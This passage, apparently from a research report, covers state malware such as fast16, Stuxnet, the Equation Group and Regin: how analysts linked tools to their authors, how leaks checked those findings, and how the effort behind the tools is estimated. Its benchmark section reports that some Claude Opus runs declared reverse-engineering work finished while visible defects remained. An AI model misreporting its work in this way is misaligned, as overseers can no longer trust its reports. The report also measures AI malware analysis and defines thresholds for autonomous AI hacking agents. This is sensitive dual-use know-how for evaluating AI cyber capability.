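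### Antiy's accusation

Antiy called SentinelOne's publication psychological warfare. The report came out in April 2026, when talks with Iran were close to collapse and another war seemed possible. Antiy argues that SentinelOne's talk of a "nightmare" was meant to intimidate Iran with a display of American skill. It also objects that SentinelOne mentioned Iran's suspected breaches of the nuclear agreement but made no ethical or legal judgement about the sabotage. Antiy points to money as a motive, citing a rise in the US government's share of SentinelOne's orders from 12 per cent in 2021 to 37 per cent in 2025.

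Antiy's evidence is circumstantial. None of it shows that any official requested the report or influenced its timing, and a growing security company might well sell more to the government anyway. The effect Antiy describes is real enough, though. Zetter, who accuses nobody, also writes that the disclosure reminds Iran's engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage. But that effect does not show what the researchers intended.

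Antiy had its own reasons to emphasize the case, since it presents fast16 as support for its "A2PT" class, which a SentinelOne researcher had criticized. It also treated all three candidate programs as confirmed targets and warned of weakened bridges and failing dams. Those warnings relied mainly on the matches with PKPM and MOHID, which turned out to be accidental.

### How much of the work AI can now do

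On 22 July 2026, Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, published a benchmark based on fast16. A model gets the sample, professional reverse-engineering software and a workspace with no internet access. It must label the functions and data in the code, find the hidden components and explain how they work together. In seven further stages, the researchers add evidence, some of it misleading, to see whether the model revises its conclusions.

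GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without stopping but never finished the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to declare the work ready while visible defects remained. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reported that two of six model families had finished by September.

In one run, Sol noticed that some of the 101 rules also matched PKPM and MOHID, and proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool. It then checked the matches, found that they formed a working set of changes only in LS-DYNA, and withdrew the idea. SentinelOne's researchers had noticed the same matches early in their own investigation, and they write that Sol's argument for dismissing the matches was better than theirs. They also stress that even the best runs contained serious errors and needed human review. The evidence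 comes from a few runs on one case, and the company that solved the case designed the test.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) asked models 609 multiple-choice questions about malware, and they answered 23 to 34 per cent correctly. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others. The questions were about logs of what malware did on an isolated test computer, so the models never had to read code. A log of fast16 running on a machine without the simulation software could show it installing itself but not the sabotage, which would never start.

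Later tests do require reading code. In Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit*, from February 2026, the best model passed 49 per cent of tasks in which it had to find backdoors (hidden ways in) in compiled programs. For DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, which followed in August, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, so that no model could have seen the source code, and then added protections against analysis. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) lists malware as one of the five kinds of program covered. The best of the first five models fully solved 31.5 per cent of the benchmark.

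OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88 per cent of the benchmark in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026). The benchmark had looked far from solved in August but was nearly solved by October. OpenAI's figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9 per cent in one attempt, well above the best full-solve rate in DAPLab's first results, so the two sets of tests may have differed in their models or set-up. The rise from Sol to Astra is easier to trust because both figures come from OpenAI.

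AI systems have also done well on real malware. AGID (2026), the Italian government's digital agency, describes an agent running GPT-5.4 that analyzed a complete multi-stage infection by itself and identified the type of malware. The agency worries about the cost and about sending sensitive samples to a company's servers. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes an AI agent that analyzed a backdoor without any background information, and its account agreed with a published analysis of a related sample. The file named a hacking group in plain text, but the agent sensibly declined to say who was responsible, since anyone can write a name into a file.

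In November 2026, the security firm Intezer had AI agents rebuild the source code of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's researchers attribute to the Turla spying group. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the agents wrote about 3,100 lines. When Intezer compiled the code, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and put the overall similarity at 92.8 per cent. Intezer calls this result "a statement about shape", and it compared the functions' behaviour separately. It did not publish how long the work took or what it cost.

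Such projects can use hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a developer who rebuilt a 2009 video game until 83 per cent of its functions matched the original byte for byte. SentinelOne used about 23 billion tokens for all its fast16 experiments.

The evidence for an AI-aided reconstruction of Stuxnet is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* reported on 9 September 2026 that an unknown researcher had published a rebuilt version. A week later, Amir (2026) suggested in *How the mighty have fallen*, but only as a question, that the work combined AI with decompiled code that was already public. The researcher also had sixteen years of published analysis to draw on. Even with the code, a researcher would need Siemens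 software, and ideally the hardware, to see the payload's full effect on a uranium-enrichment plant.

### What people still had to supply

An AI model could complete SentinelOne's benchmark without finding fast16's target itself, because the researchers supplied an LS-DYNA installer at the second stage and the public reports by Symantec, Albright and Santamarta at the sixth. In the real investigation, people had to think of searching for early Lua malware, gather a collection of old engineering software, and find specialists who understood nuclear simulations. A current AI model might recognise the explosive models from their numbers, since it has read far more physics than most malware analysts, but the benchmark cannot show whether it would, because the researchers supplied the answer.

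Somebody also had to pick the file out of an archive. VirusTotal (2025) has begun using AI to summarise compiled files that people upload. To keep costs down, it gives the model selected functions and pieces of text from each file instead of the whole program. Such a summary would probably miss the sabotage in a tool like fast16, since five leading models that were given the sample identified only a rootkit. But "rootkit" would have been a more useful label than fast16's single low-confidence detection, which nobody followed up.

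## Linking tools to an author, and checking the answer against leaks

Before analysts ask which government made a tool, they usually look for other tools by the same people. Fast16 was an unusually easy case, because its name appeared on a list that the NSA had compiled. More often, the evidence is shared code, an exploit found in both tools or an unusual way of encrypting data. For a few families of malware, leaked government files have since let outsiders check the analysts' conclusions.

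### Duqu and Stuxnet

In *Kusza szálak*, a set of lecture slides, Bencsáth dates CrySyS's discovery and first analysis of Duqu to September 2011, so the laboratory could study the malware alone for some weeks before it alerted Symantec. He had already noticed that Duqu and Stuxnet had matching concealment routines and a shared key. Symantec then found that the driver that starts Duqu was "almost a binary match" for Stuxnet's. Both programs hide inside trusted Windows processes, and Chien and colleagues found that Duqu did this with Stuxnet's code, updated to cope with Rising Antivirus and newer versions of Kaspersky's product.

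The updates in Duqu support Symantec's view that its makers at least had access to Stuxnet's source code. By 2011 anyone could download the compiled Stuxnet program, so a third party could have copied pieces of it. That is less likely because adding a security product to a list in a compiled program means rearranging instructions by hand, while the same change is easy in source code.

Analysts also compared build times. A compiler normally stamps each file with the date and time. These stamps date the known Stuxnet files to between June 2009 and March 2010, and Duqu's main driver to November 2010. Attackers can change the stamps, but Duqu also recorded when it infected each computer, so a forger would have had to falsify both sets of dates consistently. In the earliest attack Symantec found, the malware infected the computer four days after Duqu's main component was built. In October 2011,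 a new driver reached a victim about seven hours after it was built.

Symantec learned less from the victims and servers. It counted six possible victim organisations from their internet addresses, but it could trace some addresses only to an internet provider, so two of the six might have been the same organisation. The relay servers it first identified were in India, Belgium and Vietnam, and some of those found later seemed to be legitimate machines that the attackers had broken into. The location of such a server is weak evidence of who the attackers were.

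### Stuxnet and the Equation Group

In a 2015 report, Kaspersky linked the Equation Group to Stuxnet through Fanny, a worm from 2008. Fanny exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and Stuxnet later exploited both. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same or working closely together.

The flaws alone would not justify that conclusion, because two teams can discover the same flaw or buy it from the same seller. For example, Symantec's Stuxnet dossier reports that Zlob, an ordinary criminal program, was using the USB-stick flaw in November 2008, more than a year before Stuxnet did.

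How attackers exploited a flaw is better evidence of a link than the flaw itself, since programmers who find the same flaw separately will rarely write the same exploit. In *King of the hill*, Guerrero-Saade (2020) reports that shared exploit code, similarities elsewhere in the code and the way the plug-ins were developed connect five families: Equation, Stuxnet, Flame, Duqu and the lesser-known FlowerShop. He treats them as a collaboration between several organisations or countries, which fits the evidence at least as well as a single author does.

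Researchers could link the Equation Group's tools by their encryption code. Programmers can implement a standard cipher in many ways, and small peculiarities tend to carry over from one tool to the next. The group used one custom encryption library across its implants. Guerrero-Saade considers this a reasonable precaution for an intelligence agency, which would worry that careless encryption might expose its stolen data to a rival. But it also let researchers who had found one implant find more than ten years of the group's other work.

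### When the clues are wrong

Hackers also steal from each other. In *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) ask what happens to attribution when one group uses another's private tools, or releases its own tools publicly so that its attacks are hard to tell apart from everyone else's. Western agencies were interested in data that other hackers had stolen. Christopher Parsons' *NSA Summaries*, a catalogue of leaked documents, lists one titled "Who Else Is Targeting Your Target? Collecting Data Stolen by Hackers".

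Shared code is not evidence of a shared author if anyone could have obtained it. Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) shows that Nazar, a spying tool whose known victims are in Iran, uses freely available code to record keystrokes, sound and screenshots. A match with another program that used the same libraries would not connect their authors.

Nazar's dates also conflict. The outer package is stamped October 2009, but it contains files built in March and April 2012. Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020), an article on Guerrero-Saade's blog, raises the possibility that the attackers altered the dates. But they made the package with a commercial program, and the older date could belong to that program. Guerrero-Saade put the main activity between 2010 and 2013, partly because copies reached VirusTotal in February 2013.

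Analysts sometimes identify a group by its general habits, such as how it breaks in and which kinds of tool it prefers. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution*, tested this on two public databases of hacking groups and found that most groups had no distinctive pattern of behaviour.

Attackers can also plant evidence. On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled computers during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers pointed out resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools. The most convincing resemblance was in a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they build, which lists the versions of the tools used. Olympic Destroyer's record exactly matched the record in a tool from the Lazarus group, which works for North Korea.

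Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the rest of the program. The record listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program contained traces of a newer one, so somebody must have copied the record from the Lazarus tool. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

An analyst who had compared only the records would have confidently blamed North Korea. The forgery failed because its makers overlooked an inconsistency, which a more careful forger could have avoided by building the program with the older tools. Nobody can count the forgeries that worked, because they were never detected. This forgery would have done little harm to an AI hacking benchmark even if it had worked, since the false culprit was also a state's hacking group.

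### The Equation Group and the Shadow Brokers

Kaspersky did not name a country when it described the Equation Group in February 2015. An NSA spokeswoman told The Intercept (2015) that the agency knew of the research but would not comment on it.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began to publish files that they said came from the Equation Group. Their use of that name was not evidence of a link, because they had taken it from Kaspersky's report. Guerrero-Saade thinks they used it to get attention. Kaspersky found better evidence when it compared the code and saw the group's unusual version of a standard cipher in more than 300 of the leaked files.

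The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016) connected the files to the agency itself. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked its documents in 2013, had supplied a secret manual with instructions for operators to track one program using a 16-character string. The same string appeared throughout the Shadow Brokers' code for that program. Nobody had published the manual before, so a forger could not have copied the string from a public source.

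These comparisons confirmed that Kaspersky had found a real and very capable state developer, but the test was not blind. *Der Spiegel* had published an NSA catalogue in December 2013 that listed an implant for hard drive firmware, so Kaspersky's readers already had good reason to suspect the agency.

The files also exposed much that outsiders had missed, including attacks on firewalls and a Windows exploit called ETERNALBLUE, which North Korean hackers later used in the WannaCry outbreak. Guerrero-Saade noted in 2020 that nobody had publicly reported an attack in which the NSA itself used ETERNALBLUE. He suspects the Equation Group was active from 1996, which would mean it avoided public exposure for nearly two decades.

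### One label for two agencies

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of internal CIA files. In one file, CIA staff discuss Kaspersky's report and what the Equation Group had done wrong. One participant says the name refers to a collection of tools, most from the NSA's hacking unit and some from the CIA's, rather than to a specific group.

Guerrero-Saade takes the discussion as evidence that at least two groups at two organisations used these tools, and that neither organisation is identical to the Equation Group. The remark is brief and informal, but CIA staff were well placed to recognise their own agency's tools and had little reason to mislead each other. Kaspersky was right that the tools were related, but it mistakenly attributed them to one team. The mistake was understandable, because tools from two agencies that shared code would look like one team's work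 from outside.

The mistake matters most when estimating effort. Anyone who treated everything in Kaspersky's report as the work of a single unit would overestimate what that unit could do.

### Regin

In November 2014, Symantec judged that a nation state had probably built Regin, without saying which. *The Intercept* soon linked Regin to British and American operations against a Belgian telecommunications company and offices of the European Union. In January 2015, *Der Spiegel* published the code of a keylogger from Snowden's files, and Kaspersky found that it matched a Regin module.

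Canadian slides among Snowden's documents show that Canada and Australia called their version of the framework WARRIORPRIDE and that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called its version DAREDEVIL. Guerrero-Saade describes the common framework as a standard that lets the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) write compatible parts. Regin was therefore a state tool, as Symantec had thought, but it belonged to an alliance rather than a single country.

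Shared tools like these limit what analysts can learn from a sample. If allies agree to use one platform in a region and later hand the job to a different member, the malware may stay the same while its operators change. Guerrero-Saade doubts that outside observers could detect such a change.

### Longhorn and the Lamberts

On 10 April 2017, a month after the Vault 7 leak of CIA files appeared, Symantec published its findings on a group it called Longhorn. Symantec had recorded 40 Longhorn targets in at least 16 countries. New features had appeared in one of Longhorn's programs at about the times given in the CIA's dated list of changes to a tool called Fluxwire. The switch to a different compiler matched as well. A second Longhorn program closely followed a specification in another CIA document for how a tool should load its payload.

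Such a match would be hard to produce by accident, because it depends on the order and dates of many small changes. Symantec did not name the CIA, but it had little doubt that the documents and the attacks came from the same group. A day later, Kaspersky described the same attackers, which it called the Lamberts, and labelled each family of tools with a colour. The documents are almost certainly genuine, since a jury convicted a former CIA programmer in 2022 of leaking them.

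Symantec wrote that it had protected its customers from Longhorn for three years, and that before the leak it had thought the group was well resourced and probably from an English-speaking country in North America. Those judgements were good, but Symantec published them only after the CIA files were out, so readers have to trust its account of when it made them. Before 2017 the public had seen little more than a 2014 report on a zero-day the group had used.

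| What outsiders had published | What the leak showed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Equation Group's tools come from a very capable, well-funded developer (2015) | The NSA had closely related code and used it | Confirmed |
| The Equation Group is a single group (2015) | The label covers tools from both the NSA and the CIA | Corrected |
| Nothing on ETERNALBLUE or the firewall attacks | The NSA had them | Missed |
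| Regin is a state's surveillance tool (2014) | It belonged to a framework that several allied agencies shared | Confirmed, but corrected on who owned it |
| Almost nothing on Longhorn or the Lamberts | The tools matched the CIA's own records | Missed in public, though two firms had found them privately |

### Territorial Dispute

All of these comparisons start with tools that outsiders had found or that somebody leaked. Territorial Dispute, a component in the files the Shadow Brokers released in April 2017, instead contains the NSA's list of other hackers' tools, so outsiders can compare what the agency could recognise with what the public knew at the time.

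The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) explains where the list came from. In 2007 hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defence contractors. The NSA then set up a team to spot such thefts as they happened. The team's work later helped the agency's own hackers, who wanted to know who else was on a computer they had broken into. Another hacker there could watch them or steal their tools, and a careless one might attract an investigation that exposed everybody.

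The component checks a computer against 45 numbered signatures. Each looks for file names or Windows settings, usually two to five of them, that a particular attacker is known to leave behind. The driver list that names fast16 has more than 5,000 entries, with instructions for operators. Most of the instructions are to pull back because the file is unknown, and others mark a tool as friendly or dangerous. Only fast16's entry has the words "nothing to see here".

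The signatures are identified by number rather than by name. According to a former intelligence official, the operators were not supposed to know what they were looking for. Bencsáth's team at CrySyS and the Hungarian security firm Ukatemi spent a year matching the numbers to known malware. By March 2018 they had firmly identified a handful and had plausible guesses for many others.

The numbers also give rough dates, because the team added signatures in order as it learned of new attackers. It added Stuxnet's, number 8, in 2010 and seems to have added number 25 in 2011, so the signatures between them probably date from those two years. Signatures with higher numbers must date from between 2011 and 2013, when the Shadow Brokers are believed to have stolen the files. The table dates six signatures this way.

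| Signature | Probable match | Added to the list | Described in public | NSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent.btz, a worm that got into secret US military networks | 2007 | 2008 | About a year |
| 8 | Stuxnet | 2010 | June 2010 | None that can be measured |
| 16 | Flame | 2010 or 2011 | May 2012 | Five months to two years |
| 25 | Dark Hotel, a group that spied on executives and officials in Asia | 2011 | 2014 | About three years |
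| 27 | DarkUniverse | 2011 to 2013 | 2019 | About six to nine years |
| 37 | Nazar | 2011 to 2013 | April 2020 | About six to nine years |

Three of the six were public by the time of the theft. The catalogue Malpedia lists two more families that the CrySyS report covers. Duqu had been public since 2011, but the Russian-linked spying tool Uroburos became public in 2014, after the theft. In total, four of the eight were public by the time of the theft.

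The share was probably lower for the whole list, because this count includes only signatures that somebody has identified, and malware that was already famous is easier to identify. The four known cases are nine per cent of the 45 on the list, so the share is at least that high. The maximum depends on how many of CrySyS's guesses are right.

The exact number of signatures still unidentified is also uncertain. If a handful means about five, some 40 had no firm identification in 2018. Kaspersky and Guerrero-Saade's team at Chronicle, a security company, have since identified several more, including DarkUniverse and Nazar. But in 2020 Guerrero-Saade still described many of the indicators as unidentified, and in May of that year Check Point Research wrote that some of the groups remained unknown to the public.

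Nazar shows why a plausible guess shouldn't count as an identification. Signature 37 consists of a single file name. CrySyS found a file on VirusTotal that contained the name, and an automated comment there linked the file to a Chinese group, so CrySyS tentatively did the same. According to Epic Turla, the file was a copy of a computer's memory that included parts of an antivirus program. Such a program carries descriptions of many kinds of malware, so the file could set off detections for unrelated tools. When Guerrero-Saade searched for the file name elsewhere, he found Nazar, which contains text in Persian.

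### What the NSA's lead measures

Nazar was simple malware, so the NSA's lead of six to nine years on it doesn't show a large gap in skill. The file that the NSA's signature detects only shuts down the computer. Check Point Research searched it for a hidden purpose, found none, and thought the rest of the code no better than ordinary. Guerrero-Saade suggests that the NSA knew about Nazar because its own implants were on the same machines in Iran, where Western security firms had few customers. He offers this only as a possible explanation, but it is consistent with who the victims were.

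The antivirus data that misled CrySyS came from 2015 and already had signatures for several of Nazar's files. Somebody at an antivirus company had therefore recognised the tool as malicious about five years before anyone published an account of it. This means the NSA's lead over what companies knew was much shorter than the publication date suggests.

DarkUniverse is a better example of a real gap. Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* describes a complete spying framework that its makers kept updating from 2009 to 2017. Kaspersky found about 20 victims, including military organisations, and believes there were many more. In 2018 it identified the framework as the tool behind signature 27. The attackers may have stopped because the leak exposed them, although Kaspersky thinks they could have moved on to newer methods instead.

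Flame and Stuxnet provide little evidence about the NSA's ability to detect foreign hackers. A former official told The Intercept that signature 16 was for an Israeli group, and an ally could have told the agency about it. The team added Stuxnet's signature to help clean up the worm after it had spread out of control.

The list also omits some of what the NSA knew. Regin does not appear in it, although the leaked files contain a library that shares code with Regin. Guerrero-Saade thinks the agency left Regin out on purpose, so that one leak would not expose every programme. Other information may have stayed at headquarters. Canada's signals intelligence agency designed its own system that way, with implants that sent back details of a computer and a central system that did the matching.

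But some of the gaps look like ignorance. The driver list marks one of the Lamberts' old tools as friendly and another as unknown, so the people who compiled it apparently did not recognise all the tools of what was probably another American agency. Some unknown drivers that made operators withdraw from a computer turned out to be ordinary CD-burning programs. Like antivirus companies, the NSA's hackers had no reliable way to tell from a file whether it was malicious.

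This measurement has two further limits. The team could have written two signatures for one attacker without realising it, so the number of signatures may not match the number of groups. The list also dates from 2013 at the latest, when far fewer companies were looking for state malware.

Territorial Dispute's main limit for an AI hacking benchmark is that it measures who knew about which operations. It shows that a secret agency could recognise tools years before the public did, but a tool missing from public sources could be as crude as Nazar or as elaborate as DarkUniverse. The number of unidentified signatures therefore cannot show how many difficult tasks would be missing from a benchmark built on those sources.

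### Why leaks are an imperfect key

The comparisons above rest on three leaks, all mainly about the United States and its closest allies. Material from other countries has also leaked, but none of it allows a test of outside analysis on the scale of Territorial Dispute. Documents from the Russian contractor Vulkan became public in 2023, and those of the Chinese contractor I-Soon in 2024. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* analyses files from an operator who seems to work for North Korea, including a history of the commands the operator typed while developing malware. DomainTools thinks the work could also have benefited China, so its origin is not entirely clear.

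Analysts may be better at judging American tools than those of other countries. From 2013, they could search for code names from the documents Snowden leaked, and many of the companies and researchers involved work in English. Their record on the Equation Group is therefore poor evidence of how well they would do with an equally capable Chinese or Israeli unit.

The leaks are also selective, because the Shadow Brokers chose which files to publish and when, and journalists chose among Snowden's. Christopher Parsons marks several documents in his catalogue as snippets, including one about putting an implant on the iPhone and another about extracting secret keys from Apple's A4 processor by taking the chip apart. Full versions might help explain how attackers learn about undocumented features of Apple's chips, the main unanswered question about Operation Triangulation, although the A4 is much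 older than the chips in that case.

Leaks also influence the research later checked against them. Analysts found DarkUniverse and Nazar by looking for matches to a leaked list, and the same list gave fast16 its significance. When those findings agree with the NSA's files, it is partly because analysts started from the leak. The best tests are claims that analysts published before the relevant files leaked, and there are only a few.

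## Estimating the people, time and money behind a tool

Leaked files helped show who made some of these tools, but a difficulty scale also needs a measure of the effort behind them. Outsiders have to estimate that effort because a compiled program doesn't show how many people worked on it, how long they took or how much they spent. Published figures for the cost of Stuxnet range from about $5 million to $2 billion.

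### Five to ten developers for six months

In the best-known estimate, Symantec put the work on Stuxnet at five to ten core developers for six months, not counting testers and managers. At 160 working hours a month each, the developers would have worked 4,800 to 9,600 hours in total.

Symantec's dossier gives its estimate without a calculation, in a passage about how the attack might have unfolded. Symantec introduces that passage as "only speculation" based on Stuxnet's technical features. Its analysts had read most of the code and knew how long large programs take to write, so their guess about the programming deserves some weight, although nobody can check it.

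Six months is also too short for the whole project. Symantec made its estimate two years before it identified Stuxnet 0.5. The attackers registered a control server for that version in November 2005 and compiled the last known version of Stuxnet in April 2010, 53 months later. Five to ten people working throughout would have spent 42,400 to 84,800 hours. This range is only an illustration, because the team probably grew and shrank.

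### Three estimates near 10,000 hours

Two later figures seem to agree with the top of Symantec's range. A 2023 study asked what an AI system would need to carry out a state-level attack, and set the minimum at 10,000 hours of skilled human work. It started from the SolarWinds break-in of 2019 and 2020, in which hackers linked to the Russian state hid malware in a software company's updates. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. According to the study, the executives had a motive to exaggerate because the attackers had breached their companies. The study instead assumed that 200 people had worked full time for eight weeks, a total of 64,000 hours.

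The author then considered the servers that such attackers use to hide their traffic. One Chinese group had about 1,000, and the author guessed that setting up such a network would take at least 10,000 hours. The minimum is therefore based on this guess and one heavily discounted claim.

The other figure comes from the definition of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", a term researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy introduced in 2026 for AI systems that can run entire hacking campaigns without human help. Their Just Security article, *When AI Runs the Operations*, sets the minimum at operations that currently take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Twenty people working for three months would put in 9,600 hours.

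The researchers' full report sets a lower threshold of ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million. So $1 million is the minimum in the article but the maximum in the report. Ten people working for three months would put in 4,800 hours, while fifty people working for six months, which also fits the article's wording, would put in 48,000.

The report takes its figure of ten hackers from a scale by the American research organisation RAND. The scale sorts hacking operations into five levels by the resources behind them.

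| Level | Typical operation | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | 1 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | $1 billion |

An AI system could therefore meet the report's definition at level 3, two levels below elite state capability. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Level 5 work goes on for years, and 1,000 people working for two years would put in 3.84 million hours, 400 times as many as the 20 hackers.

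The three figures near 10,000 hours measure different things. Symantec's figure is the maximum time the core programmers of one tool might have needed, while the 2023 study's is the minimum for a whole state-level attack. The third is one interpretation of the minimum amount of work an AI system must be able to do to count as a highly autonomous agent. The similarity is a coincidence, so it doesn't make any of the figures more credible. A tester who relied only on Symantec's headcount would put Stuxnet at level 3, the same level as crime syndicates.

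### What the hours leave out

Stuxnet required much work besides programming. Symantec thought, for example, that someone might have physically entered the premises of two companies to steal their digital certificates, since the companies were close together.

Intelligence about the target was probably the largest cost. Slayton (2017) points out in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down. Attackers can't steal that knowledge from a computer, so they need human spies, who are expensive and take risks.

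Spies may also have to carry the malware in, and finding and preparing someone to do this takes time that estimates of programming hours don't include. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which reported that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer named Erik van Sabben in 2005, a couple of years before the attack. He worked in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The details are uncertain. One of the newspaper's sources said that Stuxnet arrived on a water pump van Sabben installed, but Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it.

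Testing was expensive too. Langner argues that the attackers must have had a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges differently. He also estimates, without giving a calculation, that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, largely by making the damage look like ordinary breakdowns. If he is even roughly right, a benchmark that scored only the damage would leave out about half of the development effort.

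Some of the work and spending behind a tool leaves little trace in the final program. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton notes that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends. A team can also buy an exploit instead of spending months finding the flaw itself. Developers then have to maintain the tool. Fast16's makers supported about ten builds of their target software, and DarkUniverse's developers kept updating it for eight years.

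The definition of highly autonomous agents does include a budget, but only a million dollars. Over 9,600 hours, that is about $104 an hour to pay for the hackers, their servers and any exploits they buy.

Organisers of training exercises can watch both sides, but they do not always collect useful data. Slayton asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers had not counted, because recording each attempt would have distracted the attackers. The organiser also thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data.

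### What did the whole of Stuxnet cost?

An estimate in money can cover equipment and spies as well as programmers. A graduate thesis from about 2012 set out its calculation in full. It assumed a team of ten, the top of Symantec's range, working for four years instead of six months. At an average US government salary of $87,644, they would have earned $3.5 million. The thesis added $242,000 for computing and $20,000 for a centrifuge, then 25 per cent for secrecy, for a total of $4.7 million.

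If Langner is right about testing, the attackers needed more than one centrifuge. A cascade of 164 at the same price would cost $3.28 million and raise the total to about $8.8 million, excluding pipes, uranium and operators. The thesis also included no separate cost for reconnaissance, although it acknowledged that the attackers needed to do it extensively.

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher who studies technology and security, reached a much higher figure in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017), which weighs the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. She concluded that the attackers, the United States and Israel, probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence. Both sides spent most of their money on skilled people, including nuclear engineers, hackers and system administrators.

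The thesis had found the opposite, that Iran spent $34 million, seven times as much as its attackers. Slayton also put Iran's costs in the tens of millions, so the two studies differ almost entirely in their estimates of the attackers' costs. Slayton's estimate is more believable because she counted intelligence as a major expense.

Slayton calls her results "order-of-magnitude estimates" and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that an atypical case can still be worth studying for its influence. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet as history, but a difficulty scale needs cost estimates for several cases.

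The highest figure is also the least reliable. According to SecurityWeek, Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA at the time of the operation, told one of *de Volkskrant*'s sources that Stuxnet had cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. The claim is third-hand and comes without a breakdown. In *Stuxnet*, the security writer Graham Cluley wrote that he found it hard to take seriously without an explanation. Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site* quotes Mikko Hypponen as accepting "dozens of millions" but not a billion.

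Some of this disagreement may be about what to count. A commenter on Cluley's article wrote that Costin Raiu, formerly of Kaspersky, had put the code at $20 million and the whole operation at $1 billion. This is hearsay, but it shows how two estimates could differ by a factor of 50 and both be right.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 4,800 to 9,600 hours | Core developers only | Analysts' judgement, labelled as speculation |
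| Graduate thesis | $4.7 million | Ten people for four years, computing, one centrifuge and secrecy | Public salaries and prices |
| Hypponen | Dozens of millions of dollars | Not specified | Professional judgement |
| Slayton | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The attackers' side of the operation, including intelligence | Cost-benefit analysis |
| Hayden, at third hand | $1 billion to $2 billion | Reportedly development | None given |

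Slayton's estimate would put Stuxnet at RAND's top level. If one person costs $200,000 a year, $200 million would pay for 1,000 years of work, or about 1.9 million hours. That is 200 times the top of Symantec's range.

### What "sophisticated" means

Analysts who have no reliable numbers often call a tool sophisticated. The word can mean that the tool is large, well hidden or free of bugs, that it exploits unknown flaws, or that its makers knew a lot about the target. A tool can have some of these qualities without the others.

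For example, Langner considers the valve attack in Stuxnet 0.5 about ten times as complex as the later version's attack on centrifuge speeds. Yet malware analysts overlooked version 0.5, which to an antivirus company looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens software. The later version attracted attention because it had Windows zero-days and stolen certificates, which analysts could easily recognise as signs of skill.

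Complexity can also be a weakness. Langner calls the valve attack so over-engineered that a small change to the plant's configuration could have made it useless. The attackers must have expected such changes, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade.

Security companies have commercial reasons to use the word "sophisticated" freely. A firm that catches a sophisticated attacker looks skilled, and its customers have more reason to buy protection. A company that has been hacked can use the word to excuse its failure to stop the attack, which might also explain the executives' claim that 1,000 engineers were behind SolarWinds. Kaspersky had both motives when it described Operation Triangulation, since it had discovered an attack on its own staff. But it also published detailed technical evidence, so readers don't have to rely on its description.

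Analysts can also underestimate the expertise behind a tool because its code is simple. Langner points out that Stuxnet attacked the industrial controllers through legitimate product features, not zero-days. It fed false sensor readings to the plant's software by simply writing them to memory. The difficult part was knowing which readings to replace and what the centrifuges would do next.

Fast16 is an even clearer case. Some of its sabotage just makes numbers smaller, which any programmer could do. But the attackers had to know which numbers to change in a simulation of a nuclear weapon, and at what point the change might go unnoticed. So Symantec's Thakur stressed the makers' expertise as well as their labour. A tester who graded fast16 by the difficulty of its arithmetic would rate it far too low.

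### Does an hour of human work still measure difficulty?

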